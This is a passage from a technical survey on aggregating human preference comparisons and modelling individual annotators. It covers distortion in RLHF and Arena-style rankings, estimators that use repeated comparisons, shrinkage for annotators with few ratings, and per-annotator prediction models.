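where a and b are the values the person places on A and B, and β sets how reliably people pick the option they value more. With β = 1, which the examples below use unless they say otherwise, someone who values both equally picks A half the time. An advantage of one unit raises this to 73%, and an advantage of three units raises it to 95%.

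By the same formula, if a person picks A over B with probability p, A's value to them minus B's is log(p/(1 − p))/β. But a single choice gives very little information about p. Choices also depend only on differences in value, so adding ten to the value a person assigns to every option would not change their choices.

Arena's ranking fits one set of values to everybody's votes. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the values of a "mythical" user who stands in for the whole population.

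### How the less valued option can win

Suppose 70% of people value A one unit more than B, and the other 30% value B three units more than A. B has the higher average value, by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. But A wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% of comparisons.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from an even split. Collecting one vote from each person therefore gives too little weight to strong preferences.

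The next table compares this population with two others that produce the same result from single comparisons.

| Population | Average advantage of A | A wins one comparison | A wins two out of two | A wins three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values A 0.1 more | +0.1 | 52.6% | 27.7% | 14.6% |
| 70% value A 1 more, 30% value B 3 more | −0.2 | 52.6% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| 35% value A 3 more, 65% value B 0.87 more | +0.5 | 52.6% | 37.5% | 32.0% |

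With one comparison per person, nobody could tell the three populations apart, even though B is the better choice in the second and A is better in the other two. With two comparisons of the same pair from each person, the first population can be distinguished from the others, but the second and third still can't be told apart.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a similar example about summaries. A third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly favour medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, at 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others. But they win 50.3% of comparisons against either, so a method that fits one set of values to everyone would choose medium summaries, even though nobody likes them very much.

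### What single comparisons can't reveal

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee finding the option with the highest average value. They measure the damage by distortion, the best available average value divided by the average value of the option chosen. With values between 0 and 1 and many options, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

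in some population. If people pick their least valued option over their most valued one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.3.

The proof uses a population in which about 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every comparison splits evenly because the minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority only slightly prefers the alternatives. The special answer's average value is 0.19 and each other answer's is 0.08, but nobody can tell from the votes which answer is special.

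When each person makes two or more comparisons, the proof covers fewer methods, because a method could find the special answer by using the fact that some people keep choosing it. The limit still applies to any voting rule that gives little or no chance of winning to an option that loses to every other option head to head. These rules include RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, but RLHF can do much worse, especially when some pairs of answers appear far more often than others. This is also a concern for Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

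Shirali and colleagues prove a broader version of the impossibility. With two or more options and two or more types of people, the ranking by average value can't be learned from anonymous comparisons under any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with value. They also show that no M-estimator, a class that includes most practical learning methods, can consistently estimate the variance of values across people from such data. The table illustrates the problem, since A wins 52.6% of the time in both populations even though the variance of the difference in value is zero in the first and 3.4 in the second.

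### What a second label adds

To estimate the variance, a team needs to know which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels per person are enough for an approximate correction. If the average difference in value is m and its variance is V, then

win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ is the logistic curve and σ″ measures how it bends. The usual method omits the second term, as though everyone agreed.

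To estimate V, they first calculate the variance of people's choice probabilities. As in the previous section, this is the chance that one person would pick A twice minus the square of A's win rate. In the 70/30 population, it is 0.375 − 0.277 = 0.098. They then divide it by the squared slope of the logistic curve to get an approximate variance of values.

Each person's two labels can concern different requests. A trained model then predicts how often the same person would make both of any two given choices. If nobody in the data saw the same pair twice, the estimate depends on the model's prediction of what people would have chosen if they had.

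In a simulation with three groups who wanted different answers, the usual method favoured a compromise in the middle. The corrected method favoured the answers with the highest average value, as it should have.

The correction can also make the estimate worse. In the 70/30 population, B is better by 0.2, but the usual method estimates that A is better by 0.10, and the corrected formula raises this to 0.17. The third population in the table gives identical data from two comparisons of the pair, but there A is better by about 0.5, so the correction moves the estimate in the right direction. No method that uses only those two comparisons can rank the options correctly in both populations.

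More generally, if A wins exactly half of all comparisons in a population, swapping everyone's values for A and B leaves that share unchanged. People also still differ by the same amount, so data with two comparisons per person would look the same as before. But if A had the higher average value before the swap, B has it now. A second comparison per person shows that some people have strong preferences, but only a third begins to show which option they favour.

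Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which someone from every type of person judges every pair, and they keep only the unanimous votes. Under Bradley–Terry, each person's odds of picking B over A are e raised to the value they place on B minus the value they place on A. The odds that a unanimous vote goes to B are therefore e raised to the sum of everyone's differences. That sum has the same sign as the average difference, so the method finds the option with the higher average value.

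Unanimity is rare when people disagree strongly. A panel of ten that matched the 70/30 population would favour B in about seven of every eight unanimous votes, but only about one vote in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, no training objective of this direct kind can use the divided votes and still guarantee the right answer. They suggest learning each type's values separately and averaging them, which uses all the data but takes more training.

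### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao work out how many times each person must compare the same two models. They treat each combination of person and task as one context, since the same person may want short answers for one task and long ones for another. In each sampled context, the person compares one pair of models T times. Values lie between 0 and 1, β is known, and Δ is the smallest gap in average value at which the ranking must order two models correctly.

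An obvious method is to estimate the difference in value in each context, limit each estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average the results. Limiting the estimates biases the average. If the true difference is 1, for example, the method keeps estimates that fall below 1 by chance but lowers any above 1 to 1, so the average is too low. The bias is of order 1/√T, so T must be of order 1/Δ² before the bias is smaller than the gap Δ. Adding contexts doesn't help, because the average still converges to the wrong value.

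A better method starts from an exact series:

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If A wins W of T comparisons, the method estimates the difference as (H_W − H_(T−W))/β, where H_k is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ is 0. For example, three wins out of four give (1.83 − 1)/β = 0.83/β. On average, this estimate equals the sum of the first T terms of the series. The sum of the missing terms shrinks exponentially as T grows, so T only needs to be of order log(1/Δ). Halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas in the first method it quadruples the number of repeats.

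This is what the harmonic estimate gives on average for the 70/30 population:

| Comparisons of the pair per person | Estimated advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.07 |
| 8 | −0.01 |
| 16 | −0.11 |
| 32 | −0.17 |
| Unlimited | −0.20 |

The estimate first favours B at eight comparisons per person. Another method might need fewer, but Aiyer and Shao prove that every method needs at least on the order of log(1/Δ). Their proof uses the moment argument from the previous section. They construct two populations whose choice probabilities have the same first T moments but whose average values favour different models. T comparisons from each person therefore cannot distinguish the two populations.

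Most people still need to answer only once or twice. Since pᵏ is the chance that A wins the first k comparisons in a row, a run of k wins gives an estimate of that term in the series. The randomised method chooses a random number of comparisons for each context and gives later terms extra weight because fewer people reach them. At the settings used in the experiments, 57% of contexts need one comparison, and the average is at most 2.3. The maximum number of comparisons still has to grow with log(1/Δ), so a few people must answer many times.

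Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated populations with two strongly opposed groups. The table shows the smallest T they tried that would give the right ranking with unlimited contexts.

| Gap in average value (Δ) | Obvious method | Harmonic method | Randomised method, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 (1) |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 (4) |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 (8) |
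| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 (12) |

They also built a population from real Arena votes by sorting requests into 30 clusters and estimating the models' values in each. With the actual mix of requests, one comparison per context was enough. More were needed only when they shifted the mix almost all the way to one designed to mislead the obvious method. This is only partly reassuring for Arena, because giving each cluster a single set of values averages away any differences between people with similar requests.

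Having too few contexts can be a bigger obstacle than having too few repeats in each. In the hardest Arena-based test, with a gap of 0.005, the harmonic method used 32 comparisons in each of 100,000 contexts and found the right ranking in 60% of simulations. Those 3.2 million comparisons are over 13 times as many as in the early Arena dataset. The randomised method used about 2.3 million comparisons across a million contexts and found the right ranking in 64%. When new people are easy to recruit, collecting a few comparisons from each of many people seems to be the better use of the budget.

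All the simulations used β = 1 with values between 0 and 1, so even people with the strongest preference chose the option they preferred only 73% of the time. More decisive people are harder to measure, because someone who picks A every time could value it slightly or much more. For a gap of 0.01, the harmonic method's proof requires 28 repeats at β = 1 to guarantee a small enough bias, and about 1,040 at β = 4.6. The general lower bound at β = 4.6 is only seven, so a better method might need far fewer than 1,040.

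### When repeats aren't independent

The theory assumes that someone who compares the same two answers 16 times makes 16 independent decisions. Aiyer and Shao's simulated voters do this by construction, but real people may remember what they chose. Gölz and colleagues allow for the opposite extreme, in which a person who sees a pair twice always makes the same choice, so repeats add no information.

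Treating copied answers as independent would make the ranking worse. If everyone in the 70/30 population copied their first choice, each person would pick the same option all 16 times, and everyone's preference would look equally strong. The harmonic estimate would put A ahead by 0.18 instead of B by 0.11, and the error would grow with more repeats.

Real behaviour probably lies in between. In the kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues, most people changed at least some of their answers to repeated questions, so asking a question again would still produce some variation to learn from.

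Habits cause another kind of dependence. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) describes annotators who click the same side of the screen when they are tired or can't decide. If A always appears on the left, a person who keeps clicking left seems to strongly prefer A. Shuffling the positions at random is better because the habit then doesn't favour either option, but the person now seems indifferent, which still hides what they think.

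A site that ranks models could show someone new answers from the same two models to the same request. The person couldn't simply repeat an earlier choice, because they wouldn't have seen these answers before. But the quality of the answers would also vary, so a different choice might reflect the new answers rather than the person's uncertainty.

### What people can share

Aiyer and Shao allow each person's values to be unrelated to everyone else's. When people have something in common, a few comparisons from each can reveal more. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume that most annotators share one ranking, so their model estimates personal deviations only for the small minority who depart from it.

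People may also agree on which items are similar while disagreeing about which are best. In the ideal point model, each item has a position in a space with d features, each person has an ideal point in that space, and people prefer whichever item is closer to their ideal point. The distance depends on how much each feature and each pair of features matters, which takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers to describe. Each person's ideal point takes another d numbers.

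Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) show in *One for All* that each person can make fewer comparisons when everyone shares the same measure of distance. With ten features, one person alone needs at least 65 comparisons, 55 for the measure of distance and ten for their ideal point. If 55 people share the work, 11 comparisons each can be enough, ten for their own ideal point and one towards the common measure. For large groups, the number per person falls from order d² to order d, where d is the number of features. These minimums assume that people report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal point than the other, and the design also needs at least 66 different items. Simple choices between two items contain less information, and for those Canal and colleagues prove separate guarantees about prediction error.

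Many people would stop well before making d comparisons, where d is the number of features describing each item, especially if there are hundreds of features. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if each person makes d or fewer comparisons, the answers generally reveal nothing about the shared distance measure, even with infinitely many people. Each new person adds d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point, and at most d answers, so any distance measure can fit the data perfectly with some choice of ideal points.

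The result changes if the items fall into simpler groups. If the items in one category differ along only two dimensions, each person adds only two relevant unknowns, so a third comparison within the category provides information about the shared measure. Wang and colleagues learn the measure within each category and combine the pieces. With enough suitable categories, this recovers the full measure without locating anyone's ideal point. The measure describes how people judge similarity, but not what they prefer on average.

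Recent work on chatbots makes a similar assumption about reward models, programs that score answers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of basic scoring functions from many users and treats each person's values as a weighted mixture of them. One function might favour detail and another brevity. Only the weights need estimating for a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimates a person's mixture from ten responses. In its tests with people, the personalised answers beat the default answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 67% of the time.

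If such a mixture describes people well, fewer repeats are needed, because comparisons of different answers all help to estimate the same few weights. But estimating each person's weights from two or three choices and then averaging them across the population could bring back the bias of the obvious method. Weights have to stay between 0 and 1, which produces the same kind of cut-off errors, and adding more people wouldn't remove them.

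Tests on people who made many comparisons are also weak evidence about people who made only a few. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment on the five most active annotators in a dataset, with 5,373 comparisons each. Other information about a person can sometimes replace comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses a profile of each user's content and no labelled comparisons. On three datasets, it did about as well as the best of four methods, including LoRe, that model each user's preferences from labelled comparisons.

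### Whether average value is the right target

Aiyer and Shao take average value as their goal without defending it, and there are good reasons to question that choice. In the 70/30 population, maximising average value favours B against the wishes of 70% of people. Gölz and colleagues call high average value "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population, and leave fairness as an open problem.

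Bradley–Terry infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, assuming that β is the same for everyone. Suppose the 30% who favour B are more careful, with a β three times as high. Their choices would look the same, but they would value B only one unit more than A, and A would be better on average by 0.4. Repeating the comparison can't tell these cases apart, because a careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can have the same choice probabilities.

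Shirali and colleagues defend the average because the obvious alternatives require information that comparisons can't provide. Suppose Ira values A at 2 and B at 1, while Joy values A at 0 and B at 3. A rule that protects whoever is worst off picks B, because its lowest value is 1 and A's is 0. Now add five to both of Joy's values. She would make the same choices, but the rule now picks A, whose lowest value is 2. B has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's values avoid this problem, and equal weights give the average.

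That is a strong argument against using comparisons alone to find the worst-off person, but it doesn't show that the average is fair. Shirali and colleagues agree that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also accept that some goals may be better defined by how often people choose an option than by its value.

A win rate is much easier to estimate, since one comparison per person is enough. But when there are more than two options, an option's win rate depends on which others it faces. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how groups with different political leanings valued each possible answer. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking by win rate, and for 136 it could change the winner. This can't happen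 with only two options, so a team that just wants to know which of two models would win a vote can collect one comparison each from as many people as possible.

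## Inferring one person's judgement from few ratings

A team can estimate which of two models would win a vote without knowing anything about individual voters. But to predict what one annotator, Eva, would say about a comment she hasn't rated, it needs to know something about her, and she may have rated only a handful of comments. An estimate based on so few ratings is unreliable, and the population average ignores how she differs from others, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the two.

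### How far to trust a short record

Suppose Eva's tendency lies a distance a above the population mean, and the average of her T ratings misses her true tendency by a chance error e. A simple estimate is

estimate = population mean + w × (own mean − population mean),

where w is between 0 and 1. Its error is w(a + e) − a. Across annotators, a has variance σ²(annotator) and e has variance σ²(rest)/T, so the expected squared error is

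(1 − w)²σ²(annotator) + w²σ²(rest)/T.

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between people, and the second is the cost of trusting noise. The total is smallest when

w = T/(T + λ), with λ = σ²(rest)/σ²(annotator) = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling, because it pulls each person towards the average. The number λ is how many ratings a person must give before their own record counts as much as the population mean. At ρ = 0.1 it is nine. (If the team doesn't adjust for which comments each person received, differences between comments count as part of the rest, which lowers ρ and raises λ.)

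The table shows typical errors for a yes-or-no label when ρ = 0.1 and half of all answers are yes.

| Ratings from the person (T) | Weight on own mean (w) | Error, own mean alone | Error, shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 16 points |
| 1 | 0.1 | 47 points | 15 points |
| 9 | 0.5 | 16 points | 11 points |
| 36 | 0.8 | 8 points | 7 points |
| 81 | 0.9 | 5 points | 5 points |

With nine ratings from a person, their own mean is no more accurate an estimate of their judgement than the population mean, but the midpoint between the two is better than either. With 81 ratings, shrinking the person's mean toward the population mean hardly improves the estimate.

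Shrinkage lowers the average error but makes estimates for unusual people less accurate. If the population mean is 50% and someone's true tendency is 90%, an estimate from nine ratings will average 70%. This may partly explain why Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models are less accurate at predicting people who often disagree with others (discussed in the next section).

### Yes-or-no labels and the choice of prior

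For yes-or-no labels, a convenient starting assumption, or prior, is that tendencies follow a beta distribution. A Beta(α, β) prior has the same effect as adding α imaginary yeses and β imaginary noes to everyone's record. After k yeses in T ratings, the estimate is

(α + k)/(α + β + T).

The Beta(2, 2) distribution is a hump centred on one half. Under this prior, someone who says yes three times out of three has an estimated tendency of 5/7, or 0.71, instead of 1. The shrinkage formula gives the same answer, with λ = α + β = 4 and w = 3/7. The estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.96.

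A team can also estimate the prior from its own annotators, which is called empirical Bayes. Tian and colleagues suggest using the recovered tendency distribution as the prior. Suppose two ratings from each person in a large pool split 25% yes-yes, 50% mixed and 25% no-no, as in the undecided population described earlier. Nearly everyone's tendency must then be close to one half, so the best estimate for a person with two yeses is still about 50%. Tian and colleagues compare this method to a result by the statistician Charles Stein, who showed that data about unrelated quantities can improve the estimate of each one.

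However, T ratings per person don't fully determine this prior. For someone with T yeses out of T, the best estimate is the average of pᵀ⁺¹ across the population divided by the average of pᵀ. That requires moment T + 1, but T ratings per person reveal only the first T. The two-group and three-group populations from the section on measuring how people differ look identical with three ratings per person, yet after three yeses the best estimate is 79% in the first and 85% in the second. The simple shrinkage formula gives 81% in both because it uses only the mean and variance. If every annotator gave just one rating, even the variance would be unknown, so the team couldn't tell how much to shrink.

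### What a larger pool can and can't do

Recruiting more annotators improves the estimates of the population mean and ρ, but adds nothing to Eva's own record. Even if the team knew the prior perfectly, the average squared error would be

σ²(annotator) × λ/(T + λ),

which doesn't depend on R. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and everyone gives nine ratings. Increasing the pool from 20 people to 2,000 reduces the typical error for one person only from about 11.5 points to 11.2, assuming the team already knows ρ. Giving Eva 36 ratings would reduce it to about seven.

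More annotators also help to separate Eva's strictness from the toxicity of the comments she rated. If she calls seven of ten comments toxic, and annotators on average call 50% of comments toxic, she looks 20 points stricter than average. But if other people call those ten comments toxic 65% of the time, she is only five points stricter. This correction becomes more accurate as more people rate the comments she rated. To predict her rating of another comment, the team can also use the average rating from people who have already rated it.

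Even if we knew exactly how strict Eva is and the average rating of every comment, much of the variation in her ratings would remain unexplained. In the facial attractiveness study described earlier, a third of the variance came from individual judges' preferences for particular faces, which a judge's overall strictness doesn't account for.

### Storing more than one tendency

Eva might be lenient about swearing but strict about sarcasm. To learn this from her ratings alone, a team needs her to rate enough sarcastic comments. If she rates 30 comments and three are sarcastic, a λ of nine gives her overall record a weight of 0.77 but her record on sarcasm a weight of only 0.25. Describing a person in more detail therefore takes more ratings, unless the model can infer the missing detail from other people's ratings.

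One family of models gives each annotator a separate output layer. A shared neural network, called the encoder, turns a text into a list of numbers, and each person's layer turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Everyone's labels train the encoder, but only a person's own labels train their layer. Sarumi and colleagues built a version on BERT, a language model whose standard form describes a text with 768 numbers. A yes-or-no layer therefore needs at least 769 adjustable values per person, while the average annotator in MD-Agreement gave only 66 ratings. The method suits HS-Brexit, where six people each gave 1,120 ratings. Sarumi and colleagues describe an entry to the 2023 competition that could use the method on HS-Brexit but not on the 819 annotators in MD-Agreement.

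*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains an adapter, a set of extra model weights, for each annotator so that a language model can reproduce that person's labels and explanations. It uses hundreds of annotations per person and does not solve the "cold-start problem" of modelling new annotators from only a few examples.

Learned vectors are more compact. In the user-token method, the developer adds an invented word to the model's vocabulary for each annotator and appends it to every text that person rated. The word's vector, or embedding, starts out random, and training adjusts it to improve predictions of that person's labels. The rest of the network is shared, so it can learn from everyone how a given kind of vector should change a prediction. Xu and Jurgens say this lets embedding models handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. But someone with two ratings may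 still have a vector close to its random starting point. Sarumi and colleagues tried a more informative start, using the average embedding of the texts a person labelled positive and the average of those they labelled negative. One of these averages doesn't exist if the person has used only one label.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, combine a learned vector for each annotator with an "annotation embedding", the average of the vectors for that person's labels. During training, they leave out the label being predicted because it would reveal the answer. With yes-or-no labels, the average depends only on the person's share of yeses, without shrinkage, and doesn't record which texts they found toxic. The model can still give the average more weight for some texts than for others, and can calculate it for a new annotator without retraining.

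Developers can build shrinkage into a trained model by penalising large personal values. For a single tendency b, minimising

Σ(rating − population mean − b)² + λb²

gives b = w × (own mean − population mean), with the same w as before. A penalty on the length of a person's vector works in a similar way, pulling people with few ratings towards a common default. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Paun and colleagues in which partial pooling struck the best balance between fitting individuals and generalising to new data.

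### Factors and clusters

Matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films and products, keeps a person's general tendency apart from their particular tastes. In the form given by *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026), the score before conversion to the rating scale is

overall level + person's tendency + item's level + p · q.

Here p lists the person's tastes, q lists the item's features, and p · q multiplies the matching entries and adds them up. If Eva's entry for sarcasm is 0.8 and a comment's is 1, sarcasm adds 0.8 to the score. In practice, fitting the model produces the features, and they have no names. Basic matrix factorisation estimates q only from ratings, so it can't estimate q for a comment that nobody has rated. Calculating q from the comment's text solves this, but the model still has to learn p from the person's own ratings.

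The number of features should therefore suit the number of ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) applies the method to ratings of notes that users attach to posts on the social network X. It uses 200 features and 34.6 million ratings, from 406,181 people on 372,980 notes, and keeps people with as few as five ratings. The vectors contain about 156 million numbers, more than four for every rating. The model has no penalty on large values, because it is meant to describe existing ratings, not predict new ones. But infinitely many vectors would perfectly fit the ratings of someone who gave only five, so that person's measured similarity to other people may be largely accidental.

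A simpler option is to cluster annotators and store only each person's cluster. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate the agreement between each pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, then group those who tend to agree. A majority vote within each cluster gives one label per item, and the model learns one output per cluster. In their Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, this grouped 11 annotators into three clusters. They based the number of clusters mainly on the smallest number of annotators on any item, so the three clusters may not reflect three points of view.

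This method depends on annotators having rated the same items. If two people each rate T of N items at random, they share T²/N items on average. That is about 114 for two typical annotators in GoEmotions but only 0.4 in MD-Agreement, where most pairs would share no items. *L2CU* (2026) does not need shared items because it compares how annotators label items with the same consensus label. It draws a fixed number of each person's labels for each consensus class and excludes anyone who has too few.

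Once the clusters are known, very few ratings can be enough to place a new person in one. If half the population answers yes 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, a person who answers yes three times out of three has a 98% probability of belonging to the second group. However, everyone in a cluster gets the same prediction.

### Demographic information and past ratings in a prompt

Demographic information can help even before a person has rated anything, because the model can shrink its estimate towards the average of that person's group instead of the average of the whole population. *What are plausible values and why are they useful?* (von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy) illustrates this with basketball free throws. Students at one school make 50% of their throws on average and students at another make 70%, with a standard deviation of ten points within each school. A student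 who makes six of ten throws has an estimated long-term rate of 53% at the first school and 67% at the second. Both estimates are reasonable on average, but a weak player at the second school gets a higher estimate because their schoolmates are good.

Knowing a person's demographic groups helps more when those groups explain more of the variation between people. At ρ = 0.1, one rating explains 10% of the variance in people's tendencies and nine ratings explain half, so a demographic profile that explained 10% would be about as informative as one rating. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a group's average describes its members, and note that the value of demographic information varies by task. Models can combine a person's ratings with demographic information. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Jury Learning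 uses one vector for the text, one for the annotator and others for the annotator's groups.

A language model can also take a person's past ratings in its prompt, so its weights don't have to store anything about that person. An early prompt in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) listed some of an annotator's answers, gave the distribution of everyone's labels for the new item, and asked how that annotator would respond.

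Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, developed this approach for a competition on modelling disagreement. Each prompt describes the task and the annotator's demographics, lists as many past ratings as fit, and ends with the new item. They trained the model first on more than 40 datasets and then on the competition's ratings, with each training sequence containing one person's ratings. This presumably teaches the model how much a short record should change a prediction, which λ sets in the shrinkage formula. Prompt length can limit the useful T. Annotators who judged whether posts were ironic had given about 120 ratings each on average, but only about 16 fitted in the prompt.

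In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used ten of each person's past ratings to predict how that person would rate a new text. They chose either ratings of similar texts or a sample that kept the person's usual mix of labels. Similar texts are more likely to show how the person treats sarcasm, for example, while the usual mix shows how strict the person is. The researchers point out that a short record may not contain enough similar texts.

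### Combining people into a label distribution

To estimate how a population would label an item, a team can predict each person's label probabilities and average them:

predicted share of a label = Σ (person's weight × person's probability of giving that label).

The weights add up to one and should reflect each kind of person's share of the population. Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, use a similar sum over clusters of annotators. Suppose one cluster makes up 70% of the population and calls a type of comment toxic 20% of the time, while the other 30% do so 90% of the time. The rate for the whole population is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%. If the annotator pool contains equal numbers from both clusters and the team doesn't reweight it, the estimated rate is 55%.

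The competition had a narrower target, which *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes as the distribution of labels that each item's own annotators gave. For example, ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2 became 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. A system can closely match those four people's ratings and still misjudge how the wider population would rate the item.

Averaging must use the predicted probabilities, not each person's most likely label. If a model gives each of ten people a 70% chance of calling a comment toxic, the average is 70%, but counting the most likely labels gives 100%. Ignatev and colleagues counted single predicted labels, and their models often predicted unanimity where people had disagreed. In one case, someone reminisced about old Indian coins and another person replied, "How old are you?" Most annotators considered the reply ironic, although it looks like a plain question.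 Counting single labels can't fully explain such errors, because a model may also misread a text in the same way for everyone, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that shared mistake.

Sorensen and Choi averaged probabilities for two of the four datasets. For the other two, an equal blend of averaged probabilities and averaged single answers did better on the development data. Probabilities are therefore the right starting point in principle, but a model's probabilities may need correcting.

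### Why the predicted people are too alike

Accurate probabilities can give the right average for each item and still misrepresent how people differ. The variance of the shrunken estimates is w times the true variance between annotators. With ρ = 0.1 and nine ratings from each annotator, the shrunken estimates have half the true variance, while raw averages have twice the true variance.

*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) traces warnings about this back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who complained in 1940 that colleagues were treating corrected measurements as if they showed the true distribution. In the paper's modern example, an experiment with marketing emails, the shrunken estimates suggest that the emails increased website visits in almost every group of customers, while a direct estimate of the distribution suggests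 that visits fell in a sizeable share of groups.

When tastes vary along several dimensions, shrinkage can produce estimates that match nobody's actual tastes. *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) shows this with points spread around a circle, where the best individual estimates move most of the points inwards, towards the empty centre. If annotators' tastes formed such a circle, most annotators would appear moderate in the model's estimates, although none of them are.

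One remedy is to draw a random value for each person from their posterior distribution, the range of tendencies plausible given their ratings. Another is to stretch the shrunken estimates away from the mean until their variance matches the population's. The table compares these methods for a Beta(2, 2) population in which everyone gives three ratings.

| Method | Tendency below 20% | Tendency above 80% | Standard deviation | Typical error for one person |
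|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tendencies | 10% | 10% | 22 points | – |
| Own means | 20% | 20% | 34 points | 26 points |
| Shrunken estimates | 0% | 0% | 15 points | 17 points |
| Stretched estimates | 20% | 20% | 22 points | 19 points |
| One posterior draw each | 10% | 10% | 22 points | 24 points |

About a fifth of people have a tendency below 20% or above 80%, but none of the shrunken estimates falls in either range. Posterior draws recover the whole distribution but predict individuals much less accurately. Stretching the shrunken estimates reduces accuracy only a little and corrects their standard deviation, but not the shape of their distribution. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that stretching can work poorly when the true distribution is lopsided. Jaffe and colleagues also develop a version that matches the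 whole estimated distribution, but that distribution is harder to estimate than the variance.

Large educational surveys face the same problem, because each pupil answers only part of the test. They use posterior draws, which they call plausible values. In the free-throw example, von Davier and colleagues simulated ten throws by each of 20 students from the first school. The standard deviation was 9.5 points for the students' true rates, 17.6 for their observed rates, 5.0 for the shrunken estimates, and 10.1 and 10.0 for two sets of posterior draws. Surveys usually make five draws per pupil, calculate the statistic separately for each set, and average the five results. Averaging each pupil's draws first would bring back the excessive shrinkage.

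When T is small, posterior draws are only as accurate as the prior. The draws in the table reproduce the true distribution because the prior was correct. If a team wrongly assumed a single-peaked distribution for a divided population, draws based on three ratings per person would largely reproduce that single peak. *What can we learn from plausible values* proves that the distribution of the draws approaches the true one as the number of items per person grows. Most of the models described above produce only one vector per person, so a team would have to estimate that vector's uncertainty before taking draws.

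A team that simulates people's answers to several items should draw each person's tendency once and use it for every item. In the divided population from earlier, half the people call everything toxic and half call nothing toxic. Before anyone has rated a comment, the model can only give each person a 50% chance of calling it toxic. Drawing one tendency per person makes half of the simulated people call both of two comments toxic, which is correct, whereas drawing a new tendency for every comment would make only a quarter do so.

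## Testing whether more ratings per annotator improve prediction

If the shrinkage formula is right, more ratings from a person should improve predictions about them, quickly at first and then more slowly. One study of real annotations found that the benefit of modelling individuals grows with the number of ratings per annotator, while another found no clear relationship. The studies measured different things, though, and both results may be compatible with the formula.

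### Removing ratings on purpose

Sarumi and colleagues carried out the first systematic test in 2024. They used seven datasets with yes-or-no labels and compared a model given only the text with several models also given the identity of the annotator. The same annotators appeared in the training and test data. The table gives results for the user-token method, which learns a vector for each annotator. The scores are F1 on individual annotators' labels, multiplied by 100. ConvAbuse contains conversations with chatbots, labelled for abuse by experts in gender studies, and ArMIS contains Arabic tweets labelled for misogyny.

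| Dataset | Annotators | Average ratings each | Text only | With user token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab hate speech | 18 | 4,807 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 8.0 |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 2,576 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 1.6 |
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 1,521 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| HS-Brexit | 6 | 1,120 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 9.0 |
| ArMIS | 3 | 943 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 0.4 |
| MD-Agreement | 819 | 66 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| Reddit verdicts | 2,500 | 46.5 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 5.2 |

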